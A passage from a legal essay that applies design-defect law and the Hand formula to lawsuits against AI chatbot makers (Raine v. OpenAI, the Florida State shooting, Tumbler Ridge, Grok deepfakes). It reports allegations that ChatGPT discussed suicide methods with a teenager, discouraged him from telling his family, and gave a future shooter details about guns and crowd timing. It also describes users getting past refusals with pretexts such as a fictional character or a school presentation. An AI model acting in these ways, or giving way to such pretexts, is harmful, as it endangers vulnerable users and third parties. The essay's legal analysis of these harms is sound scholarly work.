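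Pariente borrowed several of her arguments from other state supreme courts. Pennsylvania's had warned that requiring an alternative design could exempt novel products, for which no alternative yet exists. Wisconsin's had objected that section 2(b) made strict liability harder to prove than negligence. In Florida, a plaintiff can still offer a safer design as evidence, and the maker can show that none existed or that the benefits outweighed the risks. The state's standard jury instructions give both tests as alternatives, but a jury may not receive both in every case. In 2020 another Florida appeals court allowed a trial judge to give only the risk-utility instruction in a complex medical-device case, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020).

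The table applies the three positions to four kinds of evidence.

| What the plaintiff shows | Section 2(b) | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product caused harm in normal use, with no safer design proposed | Usually loses before reaching a jury | Can win, on expectations or if the maker fails to justify the design | Can win on expectations, as Aubin did |
| A safer design existed, but the evidence on its value is evenly balanced | Loses | Wins | May still win on expectations |
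| The danger was obvious and a cheap fix existed | Can win | Can win on risks and benefits | Can win on risks and benefits |
| A complex product behaved in a surprising way, and nothing more | Loses, unless it malfunctioned | Loses if, like Harcourt, the plaintiff relies on expectations alone | May reach a jury, depending on the judge's instructions |

Even the number of states on each side is in dispute. Twerski and Henderson say that in the overwhelming majority of states a design claim reaches a jury only if the plaintiff offers plausible proof of a reasonable alternative. Pariente cites the Kansas and Connecticut supreme courts, which found that most states impose no such requirement, and a 1996 survey that found it in only eight, three by judicial decision and five by statute. Part of the gap arises because the survey and the courts looked for a formal rule, while Twerski and Henderson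 looked at which claims survive in practice. A plaintiff in Kansas need not propose an alternative, but one who doesn't may have little evidence to show a jury. The issue angered some academics, one of whom accused the American Law Institute of desecrating the legacy of Roger Traynor, the California judge who pioneered strict product liability, according to the law firm Bradley (2014).

### How close this is to negligence

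Twerski and Henderson wrote section 2(b) to express Hand's formula in plain words. They kept "negligence" and "fault" out of the rule because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability. They add in a footnote that they did not want to be remembered as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability". Under both negligence and section 2(b), the plaintiff wins by showing that a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented.

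Strict liability still differs from negligence because the jury judges the product rather than the maker's behaviour. A company that hired good engineers and tested thoroughly may have a complete defence to a negligence claim and still lose a strict liability claim in California if the jury concludes, with hindsight, that the design was unsafe. A few states go further and hold makers to what experts know at the time of trial, even if nobody could have known it at the time of sale. Strict liability also reaches companies that had no part in the design and would often be hard to call careless about it. Florida courts have applied it to retailers and to a business that leased out a sailboat.

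Wisconsin is only partly right that section 2(b) requires more of plaintiffs than negligence does. B in the Hand formula is the burden of a particular precaution, so a negligence plaintiff also has to say what the defendant should have done. But she can argue that the maker should have run more tests, or should not have sold the product at all, without having to describe a better version of it.

### Industry custom and warnings

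Manufacturers often reply that their design was normal for the industry. The loader's maker had an expert testify that no competing machine of similar lifting height came with outriggers. The standard answer comes from another of Hand's maritime cases. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges each lost a barge in a gale. Four other tows had taken shelter after hearing a weather forecast by radio or following a tug that had. The two tugs missed a later and more worrying forecast because their only radios were the masters' own sets, and neither worked. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios.

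In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) held the tugs liable because a working radio set was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Custom is still useful evidence, since what an industry does often reflects what works at a sensible price. But if it were a complete defence, all the firms in an industry could avoid liability by neglecting the same precaution. Custom can also help the plaintiff. One competitor offered outriggers as an option on a taller loader, which makes it difficult to argue that they were impractical.

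The other common reply is that the product carried a warning. A comment to the 1965 *Restatement* supported this defence by treating a product as free from defect if it was safe for anyone who followed its warning. Under the 1998 version, makers should instead design out the risks they reasonably can and warn about the rest.

The formula shows why. A warning lowers the chance of an accident only as far as people read it, remember it and obey it, and the alternative design must then prevent more of the remaining harm than it costs. Suppose that a notice against working on slopes halves the loader's accidents, to 1 in 400. The expected harm is then $1,500, and outriggers that reduce it to $600 prevent $900 of harm. If they cost $1,500 a set, they are no longer worth fitting, and the warning has made the design without them reasonable. If they cost $500 a set, the maker should have fitted them,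 however clear the notice. A notice in the cab also does little to protect a worker standing under the load.

In *Uniroyal v. Martinez*, a man fitted a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch wheel, and the tyre exploded. At oral argument in the Texas Supreme Court in 1996, the maker's lawyer called this "an obvious misuse of the tire". The tyre carried a warning against this mismatch, but in 1998 the court upheld the award of compensation because the jury had evidence that a safer design would have prevented the explosion.

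## Applying the test to a missing safeguard

A claim that a chatbot lacked a safeguard resembles Barker's claim that his loader lacked outriggers. The plaintiff names a precaution, and the company replies that the precaution would not have helped or would have made the product worse for everyone else. But an engineer can fit outriggers to a loader and try to tip it over, while measuring how a change to a chatbot affects suicidal users is much harder. Most of the published measurements also come from companies that plaintiffs are suing.

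*Raine v. OpenAI* is the most useful case for applying the test because the family names precautions that OpenAI had once taken or was already taking for other purposes.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself on 11 April 2025. His parents sued in August 2025. That autumn, the *First Amended Complaint* by their law firm, Edelson PC, alleged that Adam had confided in ChatGPT about suicide for months and that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. It also alleged that ChatGPT discussed methods with him, discouraged him from letting his family find out, offered to draft a note and, on the last night, commented on a photograph of his preparations.

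The design claim rests largely on changes to ChatGPT's rules. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should let distressed users feel heard, offer crisis resources and "not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI also took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care with them instead. Copyrighted text stayed on the list, so the Raines argue that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse and chose not to do so for suicide.

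The old rule may have been narrower than the Raines suggest. It covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, and a teenager who says that life feels meaningless is not asking for such content. But the rule would have covered a request for methods, which matters more to the case. The February 2025 text still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The Raines' best alternative design may therefore be a version of ChatGPT that reliably followed OpenAI's rules.

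They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with a confidence score above 90 per cent. No flag ended a conversation or alerted anyone. Yet the system gave his last photograph a self-harm score of 0 per cent.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said that he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that people close to him had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI blamed the death on misuse. Its terms bar minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and bar everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT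 is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The company added that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing and that Section 230 barred the claims.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family quoted the chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. No court has decided which account is right. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last years, and that in July 2026 lawyers told the judge handling the coordinated cases that the number of suits could grow from about two dozen to 50 or more.

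The 100 referrals help both sides. They are strong evidence against any claim that ChatGPT had no crisis safeguard. But a referral is a warning, like the notice in the loader's cab. The Raines say their son got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as inventing a character. A jury has to decide how much a stronger safeguard would have added to the referrals.

### What each safeguard would have added

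**Ending or redirecting the conversation.** These safeguards have quite different drawbacks, though people often treat them as one. Redirecting means breaking off to point the user towards human help. In September 2025 a group of clinicians urged OpenAI to have ChatGPT respond to any suicidal statement by saying that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and that they should call a crisis line or someone they trust. Ending the conversation goes further. The Raines want a court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT do this automatically whenever a user mentions suicide or self-harm, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*.

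Ending a chat is technically easy. Anthropic, a rival developer, has given its Claude models the ability to do it, although ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* explains that the feature came out of work on the models' own welfare and that Anthropic regards it as an extreme measure for rare cases. A member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company deliberately trained ChatGPT not to cut off users who discuss suicide, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. A jury would have to weigh the benefit of refusing someone who asks about methods against the harm of cutting off someone who wants to talk. Automatic termination treats both people alike, so it is harder to defend than a rule that keeps the conversation open but refuses to discuss methods or plans.

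**Output filters.** A filter scores each message and intervenes when the score passes a threshold. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its filter had let through content it should have blocked, usually because it rated the content as less serious than it was, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. In Adam's case, a threshold of 90 per cent confidence would have triggered the filter 23 times, and one of 50 per cent 181 times. The 0 per cent score for the last photograph is a serious problem for a safeguard that checks each item separately, but much less so for one that counts flagged messages over time, because their number had risen from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

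**Training that holds up in long conversations.** This is the best-measured safeguard. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its safety training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. According to figures the Raines cite from OpenAI's GPT-5 report, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on avoiding self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns.

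OpenAI has since made two changes. It began sending some conversations that show acute distress to slower "reasoning" models, which it says apply its safety rules more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). It also retrained its default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fall short of what it wants (OpenAI, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). For suicide and self-harm, KTNV gives the drop as about 65 per cent on OpenAI's internal figures, and as 52 per cent against GPT-4o when independent clinicians reviewed hard cases. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of suicide-related test responses that followed the rules rose from 77 to 91 per cent, so failures fell by about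 61 per cent. On these figures, the update removed roughly half to two-thirds of the bad responses about suicide and self-harm.

**Less flattery and shorter sessions.** OpenAI has admitted that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Anthropic also works on this tendency, which its account of how it protects users describes as telling users what they want to hear. A plaintiff would have difficulty saying how much less flattery would have been reasonable. Users liked GPT-4o's manner enough for OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise in October 2025 a new version that behaves more like it. A session limit is easier to describe and costs almost nothing to build. The argument for it is that safeguards weaken in long conversations, but a limit for everyone would also interrupt a student revising for an exam. It makes more sense for minors, or for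 conversations that a filter has already flagged.

**Age checks and alerts to parents.** OpenAI's terms required a parent's consent, but the Raines say that it did nothing meaningful to check users' ages. It might not have needed documents to check Adam's, since ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that he was 16. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. The Raines call them optional and easy to bypass, and say that they do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide. OpenAI says in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that parents do receive safety notifications. OpenAI claims that people ignored Adam's cries for help, so it might argue that an alert would not have saved him. But a company alert about 20 flagged messages a week is harder to miss than a teenager's hints. Alerts can also do harm that is difficult to measure, because some teenagers will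 stop confiding in anything that reports to their parents, and a few have good reason to fear their parents.

### How far the measurements go

OpenAI chose difficult test cases and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so nobody can multiply them by the number of users to estimate how many people received a dangerous answer. Many published evaluations of language models use fewer than a few hundred prompts, with no known relationship to what real users type. The figures above also measure the model's answers, not what happened to the people who read them, so halving the number of bad answers might prevent half the deaths, nearly all of them, or very few.

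Independent tests have produced mixed results. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews technology for families, found that Claude showed crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. The same assessment concluded that teenagers should not use Claude for emotional support, because a general assistant it tested could not reliably judge when to inform, listen or refer someone to help. In 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about drugs, eating disorders and suicide. It usually warned them first, but then often gave detailed plans once they said the material was for a presentation, according to Fortune (2025). A safeguard that fails when a user gives such an excuse offers much less protection than its results on direct questions suggest.

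There is less evidence about how many useful answers are lost to safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. Everyday answers were broadly comparable with and without them, and users had no meaningful preference. If that result holds up, it helps plaintiffs, because it means that a targeted safeguard barely affects ordinary users. Blunter measures affect them more. Altman wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI's restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", but he did not give the figure that a defendant would need.

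### A worked example

Suppose that a service handles 1 billion conversations a year and that, without a particular safeguard, 10 users a year will die because of what it tells them. The safeguard would prevent 6 of those deaths. It costs $5 million a year to run and wrongly interrupts 5 million conversations, and each wrongful interruption costs the user 50 cents' worth of annoyance and lost time. These numbers are invented. The value of a life is set at $13 million, close to what the US Department of Transportation has used to assess safety rules.

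The burden, B, is $5 million plus 5 million × $0.50, or $7.5 million. The safeguard removes 6 × $13 million, or $78 million, of expected harm. That is about ten times the burden, so leaving the safeguard out is a defect. The table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the safeguard was no longer worth its cost.

| Input | Value in the example | The case fails if it is |
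|---|---|---|
| Deaths averted a year | 6 | below about 0.58 |
| Value of a life | $13 million | below $1.25 million |
| Wrongful interruptions a year | 5 million | above 146 million |
| Cost of each wrongful interruption | $0.50 | above $14.60 |
| Running cost | $5 million | above $75.5 million |

The value of a life matters least of the inputs, since hardly anyone would argue for a figure near $1.25 million. The experts would disagree mainly about the number of deaths. Nobody observes the 10 deaths directly, because a company sees conversations but seldom learns what happened afterwards. The Raines say they found out about ChatGPT's part in Adam's death only because they searched his devices. To estimate deaths from conversations, an expert has to assume how often a bad answer leads to a death that would not otherwise have happened, and two honest experts could differ by a factor of a hundred.

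The number of wrongful interruptions depends on the filter's false-alarm rate. OpenAI has advertised its moderation tool as up to 99.8 per cent accurate at detecting self-harm content. If that meant a false alarm in 0.2 per cent of conversations, a billion conversations would produce 2 million false alarms. If the same rate applied to each message, and conversations averaged ten messages, the total would be about 20 million, but the safeguard would still be justified at either figure.

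The defence's best argument is against the 50-cent figure. That is a fair estimate of the cost to a novelist who has to rephrase a question about a character's death, but it is far too low for someone in despair whom the service cuts off mid-sentence. If one in 100,000 wrongful interruptions led to a death, there would be 50 such deaths a year, compared with the 6 averted. An average hides this risk, so the calculation needs a separate figure for each group.

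Each further safeguard must prevent enough of the remaining deaths to justify its cost. Suppose the company has adopted the first safeguard and is considering checking identity documents for all its 100 million users at 50 cents each, which would avert 1 of the remaining 4 deaths. It would spend $50 million to prevent $13 million of harm, so omitting the check is not a defect. If it checked only the 10 million accounts that showed signs of belonging to a child, and still averted that death, the check would cost $5 million and pass the test. The result therefore depends largely on how carefully the plaintiff's lawyers define the alternative.

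A family can show that a safeguard was worth its cost and still lose the case. If the safeguard in the example prevented 4 deaths instead of 6, it would still avoid $52 million of harm for $7.5 million, and the design would still be plainly defective. But each of the ten families would ordinarily have to show that the safeguard would probably have saved their own relative, and a 40 per cent success rate doesn't show that. Without more specific evidence, all ten could lose. Chat logs are often the deciding evidence, because a record of months of high-scoring messages shows many points at which a safeguard could have stepped in.

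### Opacity and chance

The plaintiff has to identify a better design for the product, which includes the system prompt, the filter and the app as well as the neural network. "The same model with a filter that acts on its own flags" is a complete description of an alternative. Companies can object that nobody can point to the faulty part of a network, because no engineer can pick out which of its billions of weights produced a sentence, but the plaintiff can describe this alternative without doing so. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) similarly proposes that, for AI generally, courts should look at how a system observably behaves and treat its safety architecture as evidence of whether the people behind it took proper care.

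The objection is persuasive when the proposed alternative is simply better training. Retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, so an expert who has not done it can say little about how the new model would behave. A plaintiff who proposes this alternative needs to point to an actual model.

A chatbot may answer the same question well nine times and badly the tenth, and the company will say that the plaintiff was unlucky. The solution is to run the same conversations many times through the product as sold and through the alternative with the safeguard, then compare how often each gives a bad answer.

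Showing that a safeguard reduces harm can take thousands of test conversations. If a model answers 300 test prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100. To show reliably that a safeguard cuts the rate of dangerous answers from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, an expert would need roughly 23,500 test conversations with each version. A developer can run these automatically with simulated users, but a bereaved family would need access to the old model, which the developer may have retired. This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the maker, as California does.

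Chance is also a poor explanation of what the Raines allege. They count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as Adam made, which looks like a tendency of the model.

### Harm that moves elsewhere

A user whom ChatGPT turns away may switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards, search the web, or stop talking about the subject. These effects raise P₁L₁ in the formula, as the side effects of moving a fuel tank do.

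Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week who died by suicide had probably talked to ChatGPT about it first. This was a rough guess, and it doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths, but it amounts to 78,000 people a year. If a safeguard that ended every such conversation increased these deaths by even 1 per cent, it would cause 780 more a year. If it instead led 1 per cent of these people to call someone who could help, it would save as many. Either effect would far outweigh the engineering cost, so the calculation depends most on whether the safeguard would increase or reduce deaths, which is also what we have the least evidence about.

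This objection is serious for automatic termination but weak for most other safeguards. A chatbot that refuses to discuss methods but keeps talking leaves the user no more alone than before. Some users will find the information elsewhere, but that takes time and effort, and they won't get praise for the plan from a search engine. In California, the company would also have to prove that the harm moves elsewhere. It could do so by following up with users after an interruption, if it was willing to publish the results.

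### Hindsight

Jurors in a case like *Raine* read the messages knowing that the boy died, so each one looks like a warning that any sensible company would have acted on. They do not see the millions of people who type similar things and come to no harm. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 per cent of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. It reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so that would be about 1.35 million people a week, nearly all of whom survive.

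The calculation is a partial answer, because the defence's expert has to give the jury a number for the interrupted novelists and students. I doubt jurors would give 5 million small annoyances as much weight as the formula does. Evidence from before the death is a better answer. The earlier refusal rule, the scores the moderation system recorded at the time and the copyright blocks all show what OpenAI could have done in April 2025, whatever anyone learned later. The multi-turn score of 73.5 per cent is weaker evidence, because OpenAI published it in August and the Raines only infer that the company had not run such tests before launch.

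The objection is strongest in California, where having been careful is no defence to strict liability. It matters less in states that judge a design by what was foreseeable at the time of sale.

### Earlier models, rival models and later fixes

A plaintiff who needs to show a real alternative design can look in three places. One is the company's own earlier design, which is good evidence of feasibility because the company built and sold it. OpenAI could reply that the ChatGPT of 2022 was worse in most other ways, but the Raines need not propose going back to it. Their alternative is the old refusal rule applied to the newer model.

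A plaintiff can use a rival's model as evidence that a safer design was feasible, as Soule did with the Ford Mustang. If Claude holds firm under pressure in a test, it is hard to argue that no chatbot can. But a plaintiff under section 2(b) must show that the alternative was feasible when the company supplied the product, and Common Sense Media published its test in March 2026, eleven months after Adam died. For a chatbot, the date of supply is open to argument because OpenAI can change ChatGPT overnight, whereas Ford could not change a truck after selling it. The relevant design is arguably the one Adam was using on his last day.

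The October 2025 update looks like the ideal alternative, since it is the same product with a measured improvement. OpenAI can say that the update was not available in April. That is clearly true of part of it, because the GPT-5 models that now handle distressed users came out in August. But acting on the flags that the moderation system was already producing did not require GPT-5.

The jury may never learn of the update, because Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear of creating evidence against themselves. A judge may still admit the measure for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible when the company disputes it. A well-advised company therefore concedes that the safeguard was feasible and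 argues only that it was not worth adding.

California's rule is narrower. Section 1151 of its Evidence Code covers negligence and culpable conduct, and the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) that it does not apply to strict liability. The maker of an off-road vehicle had switched its gearbox from aluminium to iron after an accident, and the jury was entitled to hear about the change. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one trial. The Raines are suing in state court for both strict liability and negligence, so their jury could consider the October update on the strict liability claim but not as proof of negligence. Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, where the stricter rule applies.

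Rule 407 excludes only evidence of measures the company took after the injury in the case. In the autumn of 2025, the Raines alleged that OpenAI was still selling GPT-4o to minors as well as adults. Anyone GPT-4o harmed after the October update could show a federal jury the update's results as evidence of a design OpenAI already had.

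## Harm that passes through a user's own act

A family that proves a safeguard was missing and worth its cost must still show that its absence caused the injury. With generative models, a person nearly always acts between the output and the harm. Adam Raine took his own life, and a student fired the shots at Florida State University. Companies argue that such an act ends their responsibility. Courts ruled on the same argument long before chatbots existed, in cases about radio contests and factory machines.

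### When a later act ends responsibility

A defendant's conduct is a *factual cause* of an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. One death can have many factual causes, including a killer's decision and the information he used, so this test alone would spread blame very widely. Courts narrow it by asking whether the harm was *foreseeable*, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this general kind of harm, even if not the particular victim or date.

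A *superseding cause* is a later act so independent or unforeseeable that it ends the earlier actor's responsibility. Under a related idea in product law, *foreseeable misuse*, a maker must design for the misuse it should expect as well as for the intended use. People stand on chairs, so a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective.

In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him, and one of them forced another motorist off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station, although the station had only broadcast words and the teenagers had done the driving. Reckless driving was what made the contest dangerous. The 1965 *Restatement* applies the same idea even to crimes. If the risk of a later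 act is what made the defendant careless, that act doesn't end the defendant's responsibility, so a locksmith who fits a faulty lock can still be liable after a burglary.

American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions for a defendant whose wrongdoing brought on the victim's mental state or who had a duty to prevent the death, as a psychiatric hospital does. OpenAI says Adam Raine had earlier suicidal thoughts, which makes it harder to argue that ChatGPT caused his despair. But OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT about them, which made the danger easier to foresee. The purpose of the safeguards his parents wanted is to prevent suicide. If a jury finds that a missing safeguard would have prevented his death, it would be odd to excuse the company because the death was a suicide.

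Plaintiffs have a harder case when a user commits a crime against someone else. People usually have no duty to control what a stranger does to others, and a criminal's deliberate choice looks more independent of the AI than a desperate teenager's choice to harm themselves.

A user's breach of the terms of use gives the company little defense against a victim who never agreed to them. A ban on a use is also weak evidence that the company expected it, weak because any sensible company bans crime. The terms matter more when the user who broke them sues, because the user's own fault may then reduce the award.

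The company's best argument is that the user deliberately bypassed its safeguards. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), the buyer of a plastics moulding machine had cut a hole in its safety gate, and a young worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the maker was not liable for a machine someone else had substantially altered, despite evidence that it knew of the buyer's practice. Six years later, in *Lopez v. Precision Papers*, the same court let a claim proceed over a forklift apparently made to be used with its overhead guard removed. A user who strips the refusal training out of a downloaded model resembles the buyer in *Robinson*, while one who gets past a refusal by saying that the material is for a presentation is closer to *Lopez*, because the company left its safeguard easy to get around.

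### The Florida State University shooting

Phoenix Ikner, a student, killed two people and wounded several others on 17 April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, sued OpenAI and Ikner in federal court in May 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained. She alleges that over several months Ikner told ChatGPT he was lonely, depressed and bullied, asked repeatedly about suicide, and discussed earlier school shootings. According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist but gave him a crisis line only twice. It identified his stepmother's guns from photographs he uploaded and explained how they worked. It also told him when the student union was busiest and what kind of shooting attracts national news coverage. On the day of the attack, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the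 university, and then what would happen to the shooter. The complaint says the system never passed the conversation to a human.

Joshi's central claim is that the messages, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning an attack. She proposes an alternative design that would classify a user's intent from the whole record and send dangerous cases to a person. She also pleads foreseeable misuse, alleging that Ikner used ChatGPT as intended but "in a malicious manner", and that OpenAI knew this was possible.

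OpenAI denied wrongdoing and said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available online, without encouraging harm. In its motion to dismiss, it argues that it had no way of knowing Ikner's intentions and no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) adds that each question had an innocent explanation. Someone afraid of school shootings might well ask what would happen after one on their own campus, and most people who contemplate suicide never shoot anyone.

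The argument that the facts were available elsewhere is strong on factual causation. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised Ikner on the time and place that would produce the most victims (Fortune, 2026), but a student could learn without a chatbot that a student union fills up at lunchtime. By Joshi's own account, the shotgun that ChatGPT had explained to him failed to fire, and he used a pistol instead. Her better arguments are that months of flattery emboldened him, though this is difficult to prove, or that a human reviewer would have stopped him. For the second, she has to show that the reviewer would have recognised the danger and called the police, and that the police would have acted in time. Ikner asked the questions that pointed most clearly to an attack on the day itself, which left very little time to intervene. A review triggered by the previous month's conversations would have left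 weeks, but there was less evidence of a plan then.

The dispute over a duty to warn depends partly on whether OpenAI failed to rescue strangers or helped to endanger them. The usual starting point is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. A Florida appeals court refused in 1991 to impose such a duty on psychiatrists. Joshi therefore also alleges that ChatGPT "created a substantial zone of danger", which would make OpenAI responsible for its own conduct rather than for failing to warn about Ikner's.

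*Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reported that Reese Gourley, who was wounded in the shooting, sued in August 2026. Florida had sued in June, accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Aiding a crime normally requires knowing help, not just careless design. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of its motion that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported that a federal judge returned Florida's case to state court in September. That ruling settled only which court hears the case. No court has yet ruled on whether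 Ikner's crime was a superseding cause.

### Tumbler Ridge and what OpenAI knew

In the Canadian case, the plaintiffs can rely on what OpenAI did notice, not just on what it should have noticed. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI has admitted that it had already banned her ChatGPT account because of how she used it. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that she got round the ban by opening another account.

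Victims of a school shooting and their families filed dozens of suits in federal court in California, alleging that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter's chats to the police. British Columbia sued on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI's staff flagged the chats as dangerous and recommended notifying law enforcement, and that the company's leaders rejected the recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. If that is true, OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen violence, since its own staff had. OpenAI can still argue that a chatbot company is not a therapist and cannot report everyone who types something alarming. That is a good reason not to make it read every conversation, but a weaker excuse for doing nothing about an account its staff had already flagged.

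The user bypassed the ban by opening a second account, but this was very easy to do, and anyone who bans users should expect some to sign up again. To prove factual cause, the plaintiffs must still show what the police would have done with a report. The police may already have known of her, or may have lacked grounds to take her guns. The evidence on this is in Canadian records.

In its motions to dismiss, OpenAI cites the location of those records and witnesses and asks the judge to leave the cases to British Columbia's courts. It argues that the questions the shooting raises about local policing, mental health care and gun regulation outweigh California's interest in regulating a company based there. A dismissal on that ground would move the cases without deciding who was to blame.

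In early December, a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the shooter's conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). This is the only ruling so far with much bearing on the facts. The judge did not rule on liability, but the records should show how specific the threats were.

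### Grok's deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are the hardest case because the user's act and the company's design are both plainly wrong. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, found that it would alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in bikinis. At its peak, Grok produced thousands of these images an hour. xAI is both developer and deployer, and it owns X, the social network where many of the images appeared.

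St. Clair's suit, which names xAI but not the people who typed the prompts, also includes claims of negligence and public nuisance, the National Law Review notes. In California, a federal judge refused to pause a proposed class action by women or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. A Wyoming plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of her at age 11. She says he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than rival models. That allegation helps her case considerably, because it suggests that safer designs were on the market and would have made a difference to this user.

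On 14 July 2026, xAI sued one of its users, Terry Harwood, in federal court in Texas. Police in South Carolina had arrested Harwood earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he used Grok to create child abuse material in breach of its terms and wrote prompts to get around its safeguards. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first suit by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. xAI wants damages and a permanent ban. It also wants Harwood to pay for the suits that his victims bring against it, under an indemnity clause in which the user promises to cover the company's losses (Techdirt, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, 2026).

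Techdirt mocks xAI for suing Harwood over a request that its own tool carried out, after Musk had joined the bikini trend by having Grok edit a picture of himself. The criticism is fair as a matter of publicity, but the victims' claims and xAI's claim raise different legal questions. A victim has to prove that Grok's design was unreasonably unsafe and that users would foreseeably misuse it. xAI has to prove that Harwood made a promise and broke it. A jury could accept both claims, because a user's broken promise doesn't make Grok's design safe.

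The two claims are in tension over how hard Harwood had to work to get past Grok's safeguards. The harder it was, the better the safeguards look and the weaker his victims' case against xAI becomes. If Grok complied with plain requests, the victims' design claim is strong, but Harwood still broke the terms. xAI reports that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures help both sides because they show real enforcement and also how often people misuse the tool.

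xAI may find the indemnity harder to enforce than the ban. Texas courts will not make one party pay for another's own negligence unless the contract says so in specific terms. If Texas law governs and xAI's clause is general, Harwood might owe compensation for his breach but not for the part of a victim's loss that came from xAI's carelessness. In practice he may be unable to pay either.

### Making the user or the provider answer directly

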